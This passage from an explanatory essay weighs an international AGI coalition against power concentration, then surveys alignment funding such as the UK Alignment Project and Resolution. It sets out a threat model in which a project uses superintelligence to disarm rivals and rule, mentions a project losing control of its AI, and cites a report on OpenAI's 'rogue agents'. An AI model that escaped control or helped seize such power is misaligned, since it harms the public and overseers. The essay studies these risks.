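1. If alignment works, the project's board decides what its AIs do.
2. A large enough intelligence explosion quickly turns AGI into superintelligence.
3. The project can then disarm other countries, automate nearly the whole economy and stop anyone else from building a superintelligence.
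4. Other people get power back only if the board chooses to give it to them.

The argument depends on the explosion being fast, long and confined to one project. Forethought claims only that nobody can rule this out. A company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its government can watch it and take it over. A single government is harder to stop, though rivals could threaten war or refuse to supply it with chip-making equipment. A coalition is harder still, because it would include more of the countries that could make such threats. Sharing control therefore makes a dictatorship less likely but may make a world government more likely.

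Who is in the coalition matters more if there is a real chance of a world government. MacAskill favours democracies because few of their leaders want to be dictators, and because each country would insist on checks against the others. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31 percent.

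Going from one ruler to a coalition that represents a hundred million people increases the number represented a hundred-million-fold. Including all eight billion people would increase it only another 80-fold. Forethought concludes that most of the benefit comes from avoiding a dictator. That may be true of the variety of moral views, but the billions of people left out would have no vote if the coalition treated them badly.

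The coalition's agreement would be temporary because nobody knows how to design a good world government, and people might design a better one after more thought and with help from AI. Forethought also wants to fix each country's voting share in advance, because if votes depended on population, a country could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens.

MacAskill's draft requires a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. An AI could be superhuman at research and hacking for years before it could do plumbing more cheaply than a person, so the five years might start far too late. The draft also doesn't specify what happens if the members miss the deadline. Intelsat's members had hoped to replace their interim agreement by 1970, but it stayed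 in force until 1973 because it had no expiry date. That delay did little harm, but a three-year delay with superintelligence might be long enough for the leading member to make its control permanent.

### Slowness and leaks

Intelsat's founders took only two years to get from an American law to an interim agreement. MacAskill and Hadshar credit this speed to the small number of negotiators, who left the hardest questions for later. RAISE, a much less ambitious project with no power over anyone, was still a pilot almost two years after von der Leyen's promise. Governments might move faster in a crisis, but they would have less time to find mistakes in the treaty.

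MacAskill worries that bureaucracy could make the project incompetent as well as slow, and that the project might then lose control of its AI. Steven Byrnes similarly doubted that a CERN-like laboratory would do better than MIRI. Letting experienced companies do the technical work might help, though the project would then depend on the judgement of those companies' managers.

More countries would also mean more people who could leak or steal a model. The founding countries in MacAskill's proposal include four outside the intelligence-sharing group, and the data centres would be spread across several territories. He replies that one government-backed project would still be easier to protect than several companies. But a purely American project would have the same advantage, so on security alone the United States would probably do better without partners.

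### Who would stay out

The nine founding countries have less than a tenth of the world's population. MacAskill is unhappy about this, but he thinks this arrangement may be the only kind of international control the United States would accept. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap access to some of the project's AI, a share of its profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all trade in AI and its products.

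Most countries would get a small share of the profits. The project would divide half of the 10 percent equally among qualifying countries and half by population. If every country qualified, India would get roughly 1 percent of the project, although it has more than a sixth of the world's people. India could buy a larger share, but a promise to respect its sovereignty would still be hard to enforce against a coalition with superintelligence. China could reasonably doubt that promise too, and might then steal models, cut corners to catch up or attack data centres. The benefits are supposed to prevent these dangers.

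The United States might also prefer to work alone. MacAskill lists reasons for it to join, including shared costs, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. The allies could threaten to withhold chip-making machines, sell them to China or start their own project, as European countries did by creating Airbus to compete with Boeing. He thinks mild threats might be enough, because the United States would still control most decisions.

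But the terms that make the project attractive to the United States also make it less useful to everyone else. If American leaders expect AI to be about as important as electricity or the internet, they might share the cost but see little need for kill switches. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they have more reason to fear their allies' threats, but also to want sole control. MacAskill thinks an international project is more likely if they expect an intelligence explosion, but that they are more likely to expect something like electricity or the internet.

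### MacAskill's doubts

MacAskill tentatively considers a coalition of democracies the best feasible plan. It would be more legitimate than an American project and wouldn't be deadlocked in the Security Council, as a United Nations project might be. He is less sure that it would be better than well-regulated private companies, because a joint project would be an untried form of government and could make worse decisions. Like a merger of Western companies, it might reduce racing but would concentrate power.

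He adds in a footnote to Forethought's newsletter version that he has become more hesitant about the proposal since writing it. He now thinks it is more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly mild, and that companies would solve alignment because their customers want AI that works. If both are true, a monopoly is much less necessary, because no project would suddenly overpower the rest and a competitive market would reward safety. He still wants people to work out the details in advance, because a sudden shock could make political leaders want an international project before anyone had designed a good one.

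## The UK's Alignment Project and grants to many groups

Governments can also cooperate on AI safety without building AGI together. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body inside a government department, launched the Alignment Project, which funds many separate teams. It began with over £15 million. Its backers included Canada's AI safety institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.

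Researchers anywhere in the world could apply for Alignment Project grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Krista Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, reported that Amazon would also give up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), one or two people with a good idea could apply, and larger teams had no advantage. Companies could get venture capital in exchange for shares.

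The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. UK AISI's *How to apply* describes a two-stage selection. Staff first judged short proposals for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver, and shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted team then had about four weeks to improve its plan with help from a UK AISI researcher, who had no part in the final assessment. Sixty projects won grants, or about one in 13 applications.

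By the time UK AISI announced the awards in February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and others had joined and the fund had grown to £27 million, or an average of £450,000 per project. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a second round for that summer. UK AISI later closed applications and said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* mentions plans for other academic grants.

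### Three of the sixty projects

LawZero won a grant for its Scientist AI. One part of the system tracks where information on the web came from and how much to trust it, so the AI can tell facts from opinions. The parts that propose and check theories communicate in ordinary language, which should make their reasoning easier for people to inspect.

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that give people good incentives. They and their colleagues are also studying what an AI should remember. A company can make an AI forget something, which an employer can't do with a person, and this might offer new ways to control the AI's behaviour.

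Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. Current optimisers produce capable models, but nobody can predict which of the many possible models a training run will reach. The Stanford method follows a known probability distribution, so researchers might be able to steer training towards a model that is really aligned instead of a simpler one that isn't.

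UK AISI expected most projects to last about a year, so few can have finished by December 2026. It is too early to judge the programme by its results.

### How much money goes to safety

The Alignment Project is small compared with some other funders. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It is on track for over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams that include specialists in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. The OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* calls "AI resilience".

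| Funder | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million (about $36 million) | 60 projects, most lasting up to two years |
| ARIA | £59 million (about $79 million) | One programme, announced in 2024 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million | Model safety, but also biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people |
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion | Commitments in 2026 to technical safety, security and building up the field |

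These add up to roughly $1.2 billion. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend $720 to $740 billion on equipment in 2026, or nearly $600 for every dollar in the table. The comparison is rough, because some of the grants will cover several years. The safety total also leaves out many smaller funders and research inside the AI companies, which don't publish comparable budgets. But even if only half the equipment were for AI and including what's missing doubled the safety total, the ratio would still be about 150 to 1.

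The total also depends heavily on what counts as safety. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* found only about $12 million for technical alignment and oversight projects among Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants. Coefficient Giving reports $168 million for the same year, but that figure includes security and efforts to bring people into the field. Funding for technical alignment and oversight must have grown a great deal since then, because a single alignment grant in 2026 was worth $160 million.

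Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, called the Alignment Project's £27 million a rounding error compared with spending on AI development. That is true, but a funder can't use the comparison to decide how much to give. A mathematician can find a flaw in an alignment method without a data centre, and safety researchers may not be able to use 600 times as much money.

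### Could the field use more?

How much money the field can spend usefully may soon matter more than how much it has. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reported in September 2026 that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. He assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would both go public, which Anthropic has since done. Much of the money would presumably go to other causes, but even a tenth of it would be more than three times the total in the table.

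*Why We Need More Shovel-Ready AI Notkilleveryoneism Megaproject Proposals*, a LessWrong post whose title uses a joking name for research on preventing extinction, considers an even larger windfall. Politicians who feel they must do something about superintelligence might spend a trillion dollars on a vague "AI safety moonshot". Officials would then choose among the proposals they had. The people most worried about extinction have plenty of ideas but few finished plans, so most of the money would go to groups that write better applications and care less about the problem. The post recommends writing detailed proposals now, with named people who could start within weeks. It predicts no shortage of talent, because talented people go wherever the exciting projects are.

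The Alignment Project is a small test of how much money alignment research can use. When its budget rose from £15 million to £27 million, it had enough good proposals to use the extra money. It also turned down 41 of the 101 shortlisted teams. Funding them at £450,000 each would have cost about £18 million more. To spend more than that, UK AISI would have had to return to the roughly 700 applications it had rejected in the first stage. The field can clearly use far more than it could in 2011, when the Singularity Institute had no immediate plans for more money, but this gives no reason to think it could use a trillion dollars.

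The post looks less convincing about talent. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own growth is limited mainly by staff time. It is funding organisations early because they need time to hire before donations increase. It also encourages them to pay more, which helps if higher pay attracts people who would otherwise work on making AI more capable. But if safety organisations competed for the same 100 researchers and raised their pay from $200,000 to $400,000, they would spend an extra $20 million a year and get no more research.

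### One large institute

An undated proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment*, called for a single institute with hundreds or thousands of researchers. It would have as much computing power as the leading companies and would hire away some of their best staff, which might slow the development of dangerous AI. Small teams inside it would pursue different ideas. Unlike Samuel Hammond's proposed Manhattan Project, the institute wouldn't take charge of the companies' riskiest training runs. One commenter still thought the name was a mistake because of its military associations.

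A smaller version now exists, a non-profit called Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, formerly UK AISI's chief scientist, founded it with colleagues from the team that ran the Alignment Project and researchers from Timaeus, another non-profit. After funding 60 teams, they concluded that the field also needed a big organisation. Coefficient Giving gave them $160 million, more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project, though Resolution says $52 million of this depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power it needs.

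In its launch announcement, Resolution planned to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Its main argument is that different areas of alignment research can fill one another's gaps. For example, in a method called debate, two AIs argue about a question while a judge decides who is right. Game theory might show that honest arguments win when both AIs play perfectly, but this doesn't help if ordinary training never produces such AIs. Learning theory might show which strategies training can reach. Specialists in the two subjects can talk every day if they work in the same building, whereas those at separate organisations might exchange ideas only every six months, or six times in three years.

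Resolution also expects AI companies to keep their strongest models private for long periods and share them only with organisations that have good security. One large institute can pay for that security once and use it for many projects.

Resolution also hopes that AIs will do much of the research, which could allow the field to use more money. A funder can't quickly find a thousand experienced alignment researchers, but it can rent the computing power to run thousands of AI agents. If this works, Resolution wants to raise at least ten times its first target of $100 million to $150 million. AIs can already settle famous mathematical problems, such as the Erdős unit distance conjecture. But a proof that an AI is "safe" is worthless if safety is badly defined, and Resolution thinks the best human researchers still have better judgement in choosing definitions. It isn't confident that automated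 research will arrive in time.

Resolution admits that its recruiting may worsen the shortage of experienced people. It doesn't plan to hire beginners who need a lot of supervision, so others will have to train new researchers. It gives a handful of research directors, who all report to Irving, substantial control over their own hiring and research to keep some of the advantages of small teams. It also has a small budget for grants to outsiders.

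### Hiring top scientists from other fields

If people are the bottleneck, a funder might try to attract more capable ones with very high pay. Colbourn (2023) suggested in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money* that mathematicians such as Terence Tao be paid perhaps $5 million to work on alignment for a year. Leading alignment researchers would choose whom to invite. Scientists who don't care about luxuries might still want the money to fund scholarships or their own institutes.

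Yudkowsky had already rejected this idea. He wrote that famous scientists usually made their names in fields where people can quickly tell good results from bad. In alignment, they might not know where the real difficulties are, and neither they nor their funders would recognise bad work. Colbourn conceded that this might be true but thought the stakes justified testing it. By the time he published the proposal, though, he considered a global moratorium on AGI more urgent.

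Funders are now running something like his experiment. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after their first conversation. Another new non-profit, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), has founders from cryptography and other fields who want to define safety precisely and then design systems with guarantees. The Alignment Project attracted prominent economists and physicists with grants of at most about £1 million per project, so enormous salaries may not be necessary. None of this yet answers Yudkowsky's objection, which was about the quality of the work, not whether famous people would agree to do it.

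### One grant or sixty

An example with invented numbers shows when it makes sense to divide the money. A funder has £30 million and makes these assumptions:

- Each team first pays a set-up cost, which produces no research.
- A team's output is the square root of what is left, in millions of pounds, so a team needs four times as much money to produce twice as much.
- Set-up costs £0.1 million for theory and £4 million for work that needs a secure site and access to frontier models.
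- Every idea is equally good, except in the last column, where only 12 of the 60 ideas produce anything. The funder can identify the best six but not the other six.

| How the funder spends £30 million | Theory | Frontier models | Theory, 12 good ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 grants of £0.5 million | 37.9 | 0 | 7.6 |
| 6 grants of £5 million | 13.3 | 6.0 | 13.3 |
| 1 grant to a single team | 5.5 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
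| 1 grant to an institute with six teams | 13.4 | 12.5 | 13.4 |

For theory, 60 small grants produce almost seven times as much as one team with all the money. For work on frontier models they produce nothing, since a grant of £0.5 million doesn't cover the set-up cost. An institute does best at that work because its six teams share one secure site. In the last column, absorptive capacity is limited to 12 good ideas, so the funder wastes most of its small grants and would do better to give more to fewer teams.

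Using a square root assumes diminishing returns, which favours small grants. If research needs a minimum number of people working closely together, as Resolution believes, the first few million pounds might achieve much less than the next few. On the other hand, the example treats six teams in an institute as though they were independent. If Irving has a blind spot, all his research directors might share it, whereas 60 separate teams are more likely to include somebody who notices what he missed. The evidence that small teams have more original ideas is too weak to show which approach is better.

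A funder with enough money can do both, which is roughly what has happened. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a joint programme of the Cooperative AI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, offered grants of up to $1 million in 2026, while Coefficient Giving was making most of the largest grants in its history.

### Access that money can't buy

A team with £450,000 can rent computers and pay to use a public model, but it can't inspect a model that a company hasn't released, and a larger grant wouldn't necessarily help. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* acknowledges that outsiders often struggle to do research that depends on frontier models and a lot of computing power. Huo's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Sam Altman had promised outside safety researchers "employee level" access, but that OpenAI's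 pilot programme appeared much more restrictive.

OpenAI replies that companies have no special advantage in many kinds of useful research, especially theory and ideas that would matter if today's methods stopped working. Bergemann and Morris, for example, can study incentives without access to a secret model. But someone eventually has to test a theory on a large model. Resolution points out that none of the non-profits working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train their most advanced AI.

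### Companies as funders

OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the £27 million, about a fifth. A company might prefer research that makes its products more reliable over research that suggests it should stop building them. OpenAI says its money did not influence the selection and paid for more projects that reviewers had already approved. No public evidence contradicts this. But UK AISI's rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria, and any limits on publication depend partly on the funder. A clear rule that no company can veto a project or delay its results would be more reassuring than OpenAI's statement.

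Some of the programme's advisers have interests in its work, as its corporate backers do. Yoshua Bengio is on the expert board that UK AISI set up to guide the programme, and his organisation won a grant. Zico Kolter, another member, is on OpenAI's board. It would be hard to find advisers who understand alignment and have no connection to anyone who builds AI or wants a grant.

Having several funders gives researchers some protection, because a team rejected by one can apply to another. This works less well if all the funders get their money from the same industry. Coefficient Giving relies mainly on a fortune from Facebook, but TNW notes that much of the next wave of funding would come from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. If those shares crashed, funding for checking the companies' work would shrink just when the companies might be tempted to spend less on safety.

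### Research that also speeds up AI

Silverstein and Ganguli plan to test whether changing part of the model can speed up training and improve performance. If it does, any company could use the change to build stronger AI more cheaply. Alignment research has had commercial uses before. Irving helped establish reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns how to behave from people's ratings. It became the main alignment technique, and it also helped turn language models into products that people would pay for.

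Safety research will unavoidably speed up AI somewhat, because an AI that does what people want is more useful as well as safer. Keeping safety methods secret would also stop companies from adopting them. As a compromise, Resolution checks each result for dangerous uses and publishes by default. The Alignment Project's five criteria don't explicitly ask whether a project might speed up AI, and adding that question would take little effort. Sixty modest grants probably make little difference to an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but a single good idea about training could have an effect far out of proportion to its budget.

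### Nobody in charge of the whole problem

Each of the 60 teams has to reach its own milestones, but none has to show that the combined results would make a superintelligence safe. A problem that falls between two specialities may get no applications. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a search for people to start new safety organisations, warns of "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Finding a founder for each neglected problem should help, but somebody still has to identify those problems.

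Coefficient Giving comes closest to doing that job, since it provides about four-fifths of the money in the table. It is also Resolution's only funder so far. A typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from just one person besides the grant-maker who investigated it. This lets Coefficient act quickly, but it also makes a field of hundreds of separate researchers depend heavily on the judgement of a small private staff. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* programme tries to counter centralisation by offering researchers grants, offices and computing power in San Francisco and Berlin.

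A grant-maker's power is much less dangerous than an AGI project's, because a bad grant wastes money and a rejected team can apply elsewhere. But grant-makers can't stop a company from launching an AI that their researchers consider unsafe. Resolution's founders decided against joining an AI company partly because they "might need to yell" if they find that alignment is too hard. The companies and the governments that regulate them decide whether anyone has to heed such a warning.
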